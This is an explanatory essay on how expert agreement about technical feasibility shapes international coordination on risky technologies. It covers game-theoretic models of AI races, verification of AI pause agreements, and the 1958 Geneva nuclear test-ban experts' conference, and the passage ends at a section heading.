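# How expert consensus on technical feasibility affects international coordination on risky technologies

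## What a feasibility consensus is and how it could change a negotiation

A feasibility consensus is broad agreement among qualified specialists that something is technically possible at an acceptable cost. It may concern a dangerous technology, a way of making that technology safe, or a way of detecting violations of a commitment to restrain it. Governments have sought such agreement before and during talks on nuclear testing, ozone-destroying chemicals and biological weapons, and some researchers and campaigners now seek it for artificial intelligence (AI). The topic lies between the study of scientific advice and international relations, where scholars ask why states fail to agree on restraint that would benefit them all. Scholars disagree about how much technical agreement affects the outcome of a negotiation, and it could plausibly divide rivals as well as bring them together.

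In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). This wording does not specify what exactly the scientists would have to agree on or which scientists would count.

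### Building it, making it safe, checking on it

Experts can make at least three kinds of feasibility judgement about a dangerous technology, and people often confuse them in public debate. Experts can judge that the technology is possible to build. They can judge that a safety approach, a technical method meant to prevent the technology from causing a disaster, works at a bearable cost. Or they can judge that outsiders could verify compliance with an agreement to limit the technology.

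A yes to one of these questions implies little about the others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses the test case of an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any AI training run above a set computation threshold and to let monitors watch it. Verification looks fairly promising here, because a large run needs thousands of advanced chips, a lot of power, and cooling and networking equipment. But even if monitors detected every such run, they would still not know whether the resulting system was safe. A developer with more efficient algorithms might even stay under the threshold and produce the capability the negotiators had hoped to prevent.

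When rivals decide whether to use a safety method, how much they would lose by using it matters as much as whether it works. A competitor that takes precautions usually gives up some speed or capability, which is known as the safety-performance trade-off. Roussel and colleagues treat safety as a tax on capability, since tests and staged releases make a project less risky but slow it down. Experts who agree that a method works may still disagree about the size of this tax.

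The standard definition of verification is collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. A panel of government experts described it this way in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), and said it should deter violations, build confidence and detect violations early enough for the other parties to respond. National technical means are monitoring that a state can do alone, for example by satellite or distant seismometer. The physicist Allan Krass, in SIPRI's *Verification* (1985), traces the phrase in treaties to the US-Soviet Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. An on-site inspection brings foreign or international inspectors to the place itself, so it requires the host's consent. Some inspections are routine visits, for example to industrial plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention; others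 follow a suspicion that someone has broken the agreement at a particular site. United Nations principles that ISIS (2003) reproduced in a set of slides call for combining the two.

Specialists can estimate how small a violation a monitoring system would catch, how often it would raise a false alarm and how expensive evasion would be. Deciding whether that is good enough takes a different kind of judgment. Krass, in SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of the same book, treated "adequacy" and "trust" as the central issues and argued that technology could hardly settle them, because groups with different interests will interpret the same residual risk differently. Daley makes the same point about AI. So a statement that an agreement "is verifiable" nearly always combines a measurement with a decision about how much risk to accept, and experts have special authority only over the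 measurement.

### Who has to agree

The word "consensus" covers groups that have reached agreement in very different ways. International relations scholars have given most attention to the epistemic community, a network of experts whom governments consult on a problem. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, defined such a community by four things its members share: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for testing knowledge, and a policy aim. They may come from several disciplines and countries, and they need not be natural scientists.

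Haas distinguished such networks from similar groups by what their members share. Members of an interest group share values but may not agree about causes, while members of a profession may agree about causes but want different policies. He also proposed a behavioural test. If evidence undermined their causal beliefs, experts in an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas a lobby would continue. The test is demanding and hard to apply from outside, since Haas doubted that outsiders could evaluate the community's standards of proof.

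Reports by government-appointed panels need to be read differently. The classic example is the 1958 Geneva conference on detecting nuclear tests, where the delegations were made up of scientists, but on many later panels the experts have been officials. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023) drew its members from 25 countries, formally in their personal capacity. A few worked in nuclear agencies, laboratories or universities, but most were diplomats or foreign ministry staff. They unanimously adopted the text of a report that repeatedly records disagreement on the issues themselves, including whether verification should extend to missiles and other delivery systems. The panel behind the 2008 UN report took about ten months of electronic consultation after its last meeting to settle the wording. Such a document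 is good evidence of what governments will tolerate in print, and weaker evidence of what specialists believe when nobody has instructed them. That can help a negotiator, because a government finds it awkward to disown a finding that its own delegate signed.

A majority in a survey also differs from a feasibility consensus. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51.4% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. These figures describe how opinion is spread across a field. The respondents have not examined one another's reasons, agreed on a test that would settle the matter or endorsed a particular method. A survey with few respondents from a rival country will also carry little weight there. A large majority could still alert politicians to a danger, but they could not use it to decide where to put monitoring stations.

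### The same rivals in two different games

Game theory helps explain why a finding about cost might matter. Suppose two sides are developing a dangerous technology and have promised each other to use a safe but slower method. Each can keep the promise or secretly cheat. Each side's payoff is a number that reflects everything it cares about, including its security and its chance of avoiding a disaster, and higher numbers are better.

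| | B uses the safe method | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the safe method** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
| **A cheats** | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If A expects B to keep the promise, A does better by cheating (7 instead of 6). If A expects B to cheat, A also does better by cheating (2 instead of 0). B reasons the same way, so both cheat and get 2, although both would have got 6 by keeping the promise. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Confidence in the other side does not help, because each side does better by cheating even when it is sure the other will keep the promise.

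Now suppose that experts from both sides show that the safe method is only slightly slower. Cutting corners then gives only a slight lead, with the same risk of disaster as before, so the payoff for cheating alone falls from 7 to 5. Nothing else in the table changes. If one side cooperates, the other now does better by cooperating too (6 rather than 5). The rivals are now in a coordination game, often called a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

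The two sides may still fail to cooperate, because a side that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too (a payoff of 2 rather than 0). Let *p* be the probability that the other side keeps its promise. Using the safe method yields 6*p* on average, and cheating yields 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so the safe method is better only when *p* is greater than two-thirds. In the original game, *p* would have to be greater than 2, which is impossible. The experts' finding therefore makes cooperation worthwhile if there is enough trust, but it does not create that trust.

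Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the general rule for both games. Cooperation becomes likelier when both sides gain more from mutual cooperation or lose more from mutual cheating, when a lone cheater gains less and its victim loses less, and when each side has more reason to expect the other to cooperate. He stressed the fear of exploitation. A hunter who will starve if he misses one meal may chase a rabbit instead of helping to catch a stag, even if he trusts his companions. Jervis added a problem that no technical finding can solve: leaders cannot bind their successors, so a partner who is sincere today may not be in power tomorrow. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a similar list of conditions that favour cooperation between rival AI companies: trust, a shared upside, a shared downside,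 a small advantage from defecting and low exposure to a rival's defection.

Researchers disagree about which game the rivals are in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma if work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) slows the growth of capability. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous to everyone in it, including the winner, that it is a trust dilemma. Much of this disagreement is about how much safety work slows capability growth and how dangerous racing is, and experts might help to answer both questions. Formal models of technology races examine these questions further.

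A two-by-two table leaves out much of the problem. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that both games are usually inadequate models of it. Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, objected that treating cooperation as all or nothing hides the bargaining over who gets what, and that fixed payoffs hide uncertainty about their values. The table also assumes that if both sides cooperate, they have done enough to be safe. Under threshold uncertainty, when the sides do not know how much joint effort would avert the disaster, a side may keep its promise and still suspect that the effort is wasted. The table's numbers are best used to show the direction of a finding's effect.

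### How a consensus could help

The most ambitious claim is that experts change what leaders believe their own interests are. Haas argued that governments facing complicated problems often do not know what they want until someone explains the causes and consequences, and that a crisis or shock often prompts them to seek advice. In the table, this happens when leaders who believed that the lone cheater gets 7 learn that the figure is 5. Haas acknowledged a rival view, that leaders accept technical advice only when it serves ends they already had. That view, unlike Haas's, predicts that governments that already wanted an agreement will cite the consensus and those that did not will ignore it.

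Experts can also supply a common standard. Two governments that both want restraint may have no obvious limit to agree on, and a shared technical finding can give them a threshold, a list of forbidden activities or a monitoring design to bargain over. This is a more modest role than changing minds, and it requires only that the governments already want some agreement.

A third way a consensus could change a negotiation is by taking away an excuse for refusing agreement. Krass observed that it had never been clear how far worries about verification in arms control talks were sincere and how far they were a "convenient device" for preventing agreement. Gleason (2024) raises the same suspicion about arms control in space, where political and strategic obstacles did more than technical ones to stall negotiations. If respected specialists from both sides agree that monitoring would work, a government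 that still refuses has to give its real reasons, though it may be quite willing to do so. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) concluded that adequate verification of tighter limits on nuclear tests had been feasible all along, and that the main obstacle to those limits was the unwillingness of several US administrations.

Finally, a consensus can make verification credible. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) lists the ability to tell cooperation from defection as one of the conditions for cooperation, because a state cannot respond to cheating it cannot recognise. If detection is reliable, a cheater who expects to be caught early has less to gain, and its partner, warned in time, has less to lose. Suppose that in the coordination game the warning raises the exploited side's payoff from 0 to 1. The probability that the other side will cooperate then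 needs to be only one-half, rather than two-thirds, for each side to cooperate. Daley adds that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A front-runner that expects a lasting monopoly from winning has little reason to accept monitors, however good their instruments are.

### How it could do harm

The same kind of finding can make deployment look safe. People sometimes take more risks after a safety improvement because each risky act has become less dangerous, which economists and psychologists call risk compensation. Suppose experts agree that a safety approach would contain most accidents even in a hurried project, and the payoff to each side when both cheat rises from 2 to 4. Cooperation is still the best reply to cooperation, but each side now has to be more than 80% confident that the other will cooperate before the safe method is the better choice. With less to fear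 from a race, each side has less reason to risk cooperating. Such a consensus would weaken Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint, which rests partly on the danger of losing control. The other dangers they cite, war between great powers and an extreme concentration of power, would remain even if experts agreed that superintelligence was controllable.

A finding may also show that one side would gain more than the other. Perhaps only one of them has the skills to use the safe method cheaply, or would learn much more from mutual inspections. Suppose A still gets 7 from cheating alone, while B gets only 5. A will cheat whatever B does. B can see this and cheats to protect itself, so both end up with 2. An average estimate of what safety costs "developers" can therefore mislead a negotiator, because the agreement can fail even if only one party is tempted to cheat.

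Once specialists have said what a monitoring system can detect, opponents of an agreement can point to whatever it would miss and demand something better. Daley expects some objections to AI agreements to expose real defects and others to be killer amendments "masquerading as engineering requirements". Meeting a stricter standard usually requires more intrusive monitoring, and Krass pointed out that the data that prove compliance to one government agency can help another agency aim its missiles. A government that fears espionage will then offer less access, which leaves more uncertainty for opponents to cite. Haas noted that leaders who would rather not decide may also cite technical information to justify waiting, or to spread the blame if a policy fails.

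Negotiators do not have to reject an agreement because it falls short of the experts' standard. The 2008 UN panel, whose members included officials from the United States, Russia and China, advised that when states cannot verify an agreement with confidence, they may consider going ahead with it by other means.

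## Formal models of races and treaties

The payoff table in the previous section fixes in advance what each side gives up for safety and lets each side move once. Real rivals learn over time, can delay decisions, and watch each other while they wait. Economists and political scientists have built models of technology races with these features. In several of these models, an advance in safety can make a disaster more likely or an agreement harder to keep.

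### Waiting, deploying and cutting corners

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, analysed a race between two states to deploy a technology that would give the winner a strategic advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and each knows the other's level. In each period, the states simultaneously choose whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys can use the strongest version its knowledge allows or a weaker one, which is less likely to win but also less likely to cause a disaster, because the state understands it better. A state at the lowest level has no weaker version, so it must either wait or accept the higher risk of disaster.

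The race ends if, during a period, one state succeeds or there is a disaster, which harms both states equally. Otherwise, each state may move up a level of knowledge before the next period. A state that reaches the top level has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

Each state most wants to win and least wants a disaster. Stafford and colleagues use "enmity" to mean how bad it would be for a state to lose to its rival. Enmity is low between allies, who can live with each other's success, and high between adversaries. If a state waits, its eventual deployment will be safer, but the rival may win first or cause a disaster by deploying too soon. Fear of a reckless rival can therefore make even a cautious leader hurry, because winning quickly ends the risk that the rival will cause a disaster.

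Enmity also affects how the lagging state behaves. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, it holds back until it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance of winning, it gambles on a version of the technology it does not understand well. The shared risk then falls when the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance more safely.

### When a safer method raises the risk

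In this model, making the strongest version safer lowers the risk of each deployment but also makes states more willing to deploy it, an effect called risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues found that when states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation can offset part of the benefit of making them safer, or even outweigh it.

A much simpler, invented example shows how. Suppose a state gains 10 from winning and loses 40 in a disaster, and deploying always leads to one or the other. The table gives the state's choice at three levels of risk, first when it loses nothing by waiting and then when it loses 6 by waiting because a rival wins.

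| Risk if the state deploys | Value of deploying | If waiting costs nothing | If waiting costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 − 12 = −5 | Waits; actual risk 0% | Deploys; actual risk 30% |
| 10% | 9 − 4 = 5 | Deploys; actual risk 10% | Deploys; actual risk 10% |
| 1% | 9.9 − 0.4 = 9.5 | Deploys; actual risk 1% | Deploys; actual risk 1% |

When the state loses nothing by waiting and deploying carries a 30% risk of disaster, it doesn't deploy, so the actual risk is zero. If experts then agree on a method that cuts the risk of deploying to 10%, the state deploys, and the actual risk rises to 10%. A further improvement lowers it to 1%. The state is better off after each improvement, but everyone else now faces a risk they didn't face at the start and gets no share of the benefits.

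When a rival will win if the state waits, waiting is worth −6 and deploying at 30% risk is worth −5, so the state deploys even without the method. The same method then cuts the actual risk from 30% to 10%. The reversal is therefore less likely when enmity is high, because the state is already deploying. The state deploys when the risk is below 20% if waiting is worth 0, and below 32% if waiting is worth −6. The reversal can still happen if a method reduces the risk from 40% to 30%, because a state facing such a rival would wait at 40% but deploy at 30%. High enmity is still bad overall, since it makes the state willing to run a 30% risk.

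In the full model, states that avoid the strongest version may deploy the weaker one, so the starting risk is often above zero and a large enough safety improvement can leave everyone safer. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results with rivals until the results are good enough to reduce the danger substantially, or work on the weaker version so that states prefer it. This advice is hard to apply because the break-even point depends on how much governments fear losing, which safety specialists are poorly placed to estimate.

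### Safety progress that favours restraint

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that one kind of safety progress does encourage restraint. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero to full speed. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate *g*, slower than full speed. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

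In the simplest case, the hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) is the same everywhere above the threshold. The firms' behavior then depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability and β is the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. Below the lower cutoff, a firm that races earns more, whatever its rival does, than it would if both kept to the safe pace permanently. Between the cutoffs, racing and keeping to the safe pace are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by being the only one to deviate. Above the upper cutoff, keeping to the safe pace is still an equilibrium, but all-out racing is not.

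The effect of safety progress depends on its type. For example, let α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so that the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, the firms may either race or keep to the safe pace. If safety research speeds up and *g* rises to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing stops being an equilibrium. If instead *g* stays at 0.5 but researchers make it less dangerous to be above the threshold, so that the hazard drops to 0.4, the firms can no longer sustain the safe pace.

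Faster safety research lets a firm that stays safe advance more quickly, so the firm gives up less by being careful. A lower hazard reduces the penalty for being careless, which produces risk compensation. If experts say a safety approach "works", a negotiator would need to know which of these effects they mean. However, Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety progresses almost as fast as the firms can develop.

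A shared judgement that the technology isn't worth its risks would not necessarily stop a race either. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. In their model, once the market exceeds a critical size, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma and race even though they all know that achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

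### Telling rivals how strong the other side is

Experts can also inform governments about each other's progress. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines whether such information makes a race safer. Each of two states has a research capability and chooses a level of safety, which is the probability that it avoids a disaster if it wins. Each unit of safety reduces its performance in the race by one unit. The better performer is more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on the race's "decisiveness". When decisiveness is low, luck matters a great deal, while in a highly decisive race a small lead almost guarantees victory.

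Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which states know neither side's capabilities, only their own, or both. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge, since a state that doesn't know its own capabilities has little reason to bet on cutting corners. When private knowledge becomes public, states compete less if they discover a wide gap but cut safety drastically if they discover they are nearly level. Overall, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In the example they plotted, the switch came at a decisiveness of 6, but that number has no obvious real-world equivalent, so the model can't be used to tell whether public knowledge would make an actual race safer.

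Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a race becomes more decisive, in this model's sense, as scientists become surer how to reach the goal. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States then sharply increased its spending and gave safety less weight relative to speed. If this argument is right, expert agreement that a dangerous technology is feasible makes the race to build it riskier. But the United States had also entered the war by 1942, which would explain much of the hurry by itself.

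Their other historical evidence is also thin, with only one case for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information. The most interesting case is the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four.

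Openness looks better in models where rivals can react to what they learn. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state sets its safety level once, so information about a rival can only change how much risk it takes. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other over time and add a delay between building a system internally and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival responds. When the hazard is intermediate, the firms can keep to the safe pace only if the delay is short enough, and they would gain from letting outside evaluators report on their internal systems. The same disclosure might therefore help enforce an agreement but set off a sprint if there is no agreement.

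### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the laggard gives up pursuing the most powerful technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and inspects them to check that they are not building weapons. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard gains knowledge without paying for the research, and the leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken. Both also face fewer accidents, because the laggard uses only what the leader has already tried.

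Paying the laggard to stay out of the race may not work. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until it can no longer credibly threaten to start racing again and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honour the bargain.

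When the rewards of winning are high, the deal works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead has little to fear from a race. The deal can sometimes hold without perfect monitoring. Even if the laggard could do research in secret, the cost and the added risk of accidents may outweigh a small chance of winning a distant prize.

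Stafford and Trager see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real bargain of this kind, since it promised civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. But some scholars deny that the United States intended such an exchange, and there is some evidence that states that received civilian help became more likely to seek weapons. The model also assumes that both sides can measure how much knowledge changes hands. For AI, specialists from both countries would have to agree on that measure before the leader could prove that it was keeping its promise.

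### The price of being watched

A government may refuse verification that experts consider technically feasible. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that it exposes the state to attack. Suppose that inspectors need to see 60% of a country's military sites to catch cheating, while its government believes that showing them more than 40% would help an enemy plan a strike. No inspection scheme can meet both requirements, even if experts agree that the inspectors would catch any cheating. A better instrument would help if it reduced the share of sites that inspectors need to see.

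*The Manhattan Trap* applies this argument to AI. Inspectors need to see more when permitted and forbidden uses of a technology are hard to tell apart, and they learn more that is unrelated to the agreement when a country has built the technology into its other activities. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more optimistic about an agreement limited to superintelligence, which they think could succeed even if its monitoring struck an imperfect balance between detecting violations and exposing unrelated information.

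Monitoring also costs money, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much of it two rivals would pay for. In the model, a leader and a follower agree to pause AI development, but each could secretly break the pause. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. If monitors detect cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both end up in the open race.

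Let *m* be the average number of findings that monitoring would produce per month of cheating, and *w* the number of months in which the other country can still respond. The probability that cheating goes undetected for those *w* months is e^(−*mw*). Setting the cheater's expected payoff equal to 2.5 gives the least monitoring that deters cheating, which is *m* = ln(2.2/1.5)/*w*, or about 0.38/*w*. With a 12-month window, this is 0.032 findings per month. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. This is above the minimum, so an agreement is possible.

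The minimum is also surprisingly low. Monitors need to catch a cheat in time in only about 32% of cases to make cheating unprofitable. An expert panel that asked whether monitoring could detect nearly all violations would be setting a much higher standard than deterrence requires. A government might still insist on the higher standard, since a rival that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time.

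The room for agreement shrinks as the pause goes on. Because computing power keeps growing, a secret programme could catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause, but in 5.7 months two years later. Once catching up takes less than 6.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries will pay. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement viable until month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the beginning. On these assumptions, the cost of verification is the most important figure, and experts who agreed only that verification was "possible" would leave it out.

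Progress on safety can lengthen or shorten the agreement's life. If both countries do the same safety research for as long as they comply, cooperation becomes more valuable and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. A method that also protects countries that race shortens the agreement. Gan sets the risk of disaster in an open race at 40%. Lowering it to 30%, with the rest of the formulas unchanged, raises the window that the agreement needs to about 10.3 months, and the agreement fails shortly before month 6. Gan found a similar pattern with risks taken from a simulation of AI development. When full-speed development carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, the agreement was viable only for the first tenth of a month. At 75%, it was viable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. It could not begin earlier because the leader would rather let a cheat win than restart such a dangerous race.

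These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they show the direction of each effect, not how long a real pause would last. The calculation also counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If it included the loss of security that concerns Coe and Vaynman, governments would accept less monitoring, and some agreements that look viable here would fail.

### Believing the same experts

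All these models assume that both sides accept the same facts about danger and detection, so neither can dismiss a finding because it came from a rival's laboratory. Real governments might never reach that agreement. The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* know exactly how likely each version is to cause a disaster. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model see the same safety threshold, and the monitors in Gan's model issue public findings that are always true. Even Emery-Xu and colleagues, who let states hide their capabilities, assume that both states know how much a given investment in safety reduces the risk.

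Suppose that two states like the one in the example both put the risk at 30% and are content to wait. Experts then announce a method that cuts the risk to 10%, and only one state believes them. That state deploys. The other now stands to lose 6 if it waits, so it deploys too, at what it still considers a 30% risk. This rough arithmetic ignores how each deployment changes the other state's chances of winning and of disaster, but it shows how a safety finding that only one side trusts could start a race that neither wanted. A mistaken consensus could be just as dangerous. If both states accept 10% and the true figure is 30%, they deploy at a risk they would have refused had they known it.

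Other simplifications limit what the models can show. They treat each state or firm as a single decision-maker, ignoring internal disagreements. Stafford and colleagues consider only states that would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster, and a government that regarded defeat as equally bad would behave more recklessly. Where their model has several equilibria, they focus on the least dangerous one, so their warning about risk compensation applies even to rivals that coordinate well. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player AI race model, assumes that knowledge about safety grows at the same fixed rate for both players, regardless of how much they spend on it. Most of these models also assume that the players know the level of danger, whereas players in laboratory threshold games do not know how much effort will be enough.

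The models also leave out governments' incentives to promote risk estimates that suit them. A government that wants to deploy a technology has a reason to promote low estimates, and one that is falling behind has a reason to promote high ones, whatever its own scientists privately believe.

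## The nuclear test ban talks of 1958 to 1963

In August 1958, scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and six other countries agreed that monitoring a ban on nuclear tests was technically feasible. Sixteen months later, American and Soviet scientists studying the same measurements could not agree on how many earthquakes a year would look like a small nuclear explosion. The treaty their governments signed in 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not the underground tests that the scientists had argued about.

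### Technical talks before political ones

Radioactive fallout turned nuclear testing into an international issue. In 1954 a 15-megaton American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Both superpowers were soon willing to discuss a ban, but they disagreed about the first step. The United States wanted a monitoring system before it signed any agreement, because it feared that the Soviet Union, a closed society, could test in secret. The Soviet Union wanted testing to stop first, and objected that inspections without a treaty would help American spies.

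On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a long series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. President Eisenhower replied by proposing a meeting of technical experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused, arguing that a ban was a political matter and that the proposal was a way of delaying it. Eisenhower wrote back that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect", and Khrushchev agreed in May. The two governments understood this sentence differently, as Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT). The Soviet side expected a treaty to follow once the experts had dealt with the details, while the American side wanted to find out whether a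 treaty was possible.

Early in 1958, a US government panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe studied whether a test ban could be monitored. Its members came from the President's Science Advisory Committee, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the country's nuclear weapons. They concluded that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, together with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) The panel also judged that a ban would carry small risks and large political advantages for the United States. Opponents of a ban pointed out that the panel included no diplomats or political scientists, and the physicist Edward Teller complained that it had ignored deliberate cheating. When Bethe presented the findings to the National Security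 Council, its members spent about 40 minutes on the military balance and five on detection, according to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* by Jacobson and Stein (1966), who interviewed Eisenhower and most of the American scientists involved.

To balance the American delegation, officials picked an opponent of a ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman, James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The State Department sent only junior advisers, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the American experts to treat their job as purely technical. Nobody told them how large an undetected explosion the United States could tolerate, though the size of any monitoring network would depend on that figure.

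### Three networks and one report

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The delegates readily agreed that explosions in the air and the sea were detectable, since these produce sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion may release no debris, so distant stations must rely on seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

Western delegates accepted only one method of distinguishing explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should move up first at every station, whereas in an earthquake it moves down first at some stations. This "first motion" test requires a signal strong enough at several stations to show which way the ground moved. Western delegates would not rely on stations that the Soviet Union ran alone, because a technician could make an explosion look like an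 earthquake by switching a few wires.

The experts considered three networks, which differed mainly in the smallest underground explosion that they could identify.

| Proposal | Control posts | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | By a Western estimate, identifies 5% of events at 1 kiloton, 50% at 5 and 90% at 20 |
| American | About 650 | Identifies 90% of events at 1 kiloton |
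| British | 160 to 170 on land, plus about 10 ships | Identifies 90% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons, and few at 1 kiloton |

William Penney, the head of the British delegation, made the proposal, and both sides accepted it within a week. It would leave some earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more unidentified each year, 20 by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. Inspectors would have to visit the sites to rule out a bomb.

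The experts' choice of 5 kilotons also determined how much undetected testing each country would have to tolerate. At the meeting where Penney presented his network, Fisk suggested a report that would describe all three networks and their limits. The Soviet chairman, the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, would accept only a report that recommended a single network. Over the next few days Fisk tried to find out from Washington whether the risk of Penney's network was acceptable, but he could not get a judgement before the two sides agreed on it.

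The Soviet delegation also made concessions. Scoville, who advised the Western delegation, listed three in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA declassified in 1993: occasional flights over Soviet territory with foreign observers on board, 15 to 20 control posts inside the country with at least 30 staff each, and the principle of on-site inspection. Many of the American delegates had arrived suspecting that the Soviet Union wanted a weak system so that it could test in secret, but Scoville reported that the talks had changed the minds of everyone he asked. Soviet scientists had pressed for a network sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton explosions, which a government planning to cheat would have been unlikely to request.

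The delegates announced that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, "with certain capabilities and limitations". Their agreement left open who could order an inspection. The West wanted one after every suspicious event, while the Soviet Union wanted a separate decision, subject to a veto, in each case. The delegates also had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American test Rainier of September 1957. The most distant station to record it was in Alaska, where the instrument picked up many other signals of similar size on the same day. Earth scientists as a profession had not reached a consensus on detection. When a Senate subcommittee surveyed 35 of them that June, some said stations could detect underground tests, some said they could detect only certain ones, and others said nobody knew enough to generalise.

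The experts' report still changed what governments did. On 22 August, the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to open formal negotiations on 31 October and to suspend American tests for a year from that date, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Jacobson and Stein attribute his speed to pressure on the United States to make the next move. American officials had long said that the main obstacle to disarmament was the lack of agreement on controls, and the experts' agreement removed that excuse for refusing to negotiate. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission still opposed a stand-alone ban. They accepted the offer only after the State Department agreed that any further suspension would depend on progress in other areas of arms control. All three nuclear powers tested heavily until the talks opened, and the pause that followed lasted nearly three years.

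### New data and a large cavity

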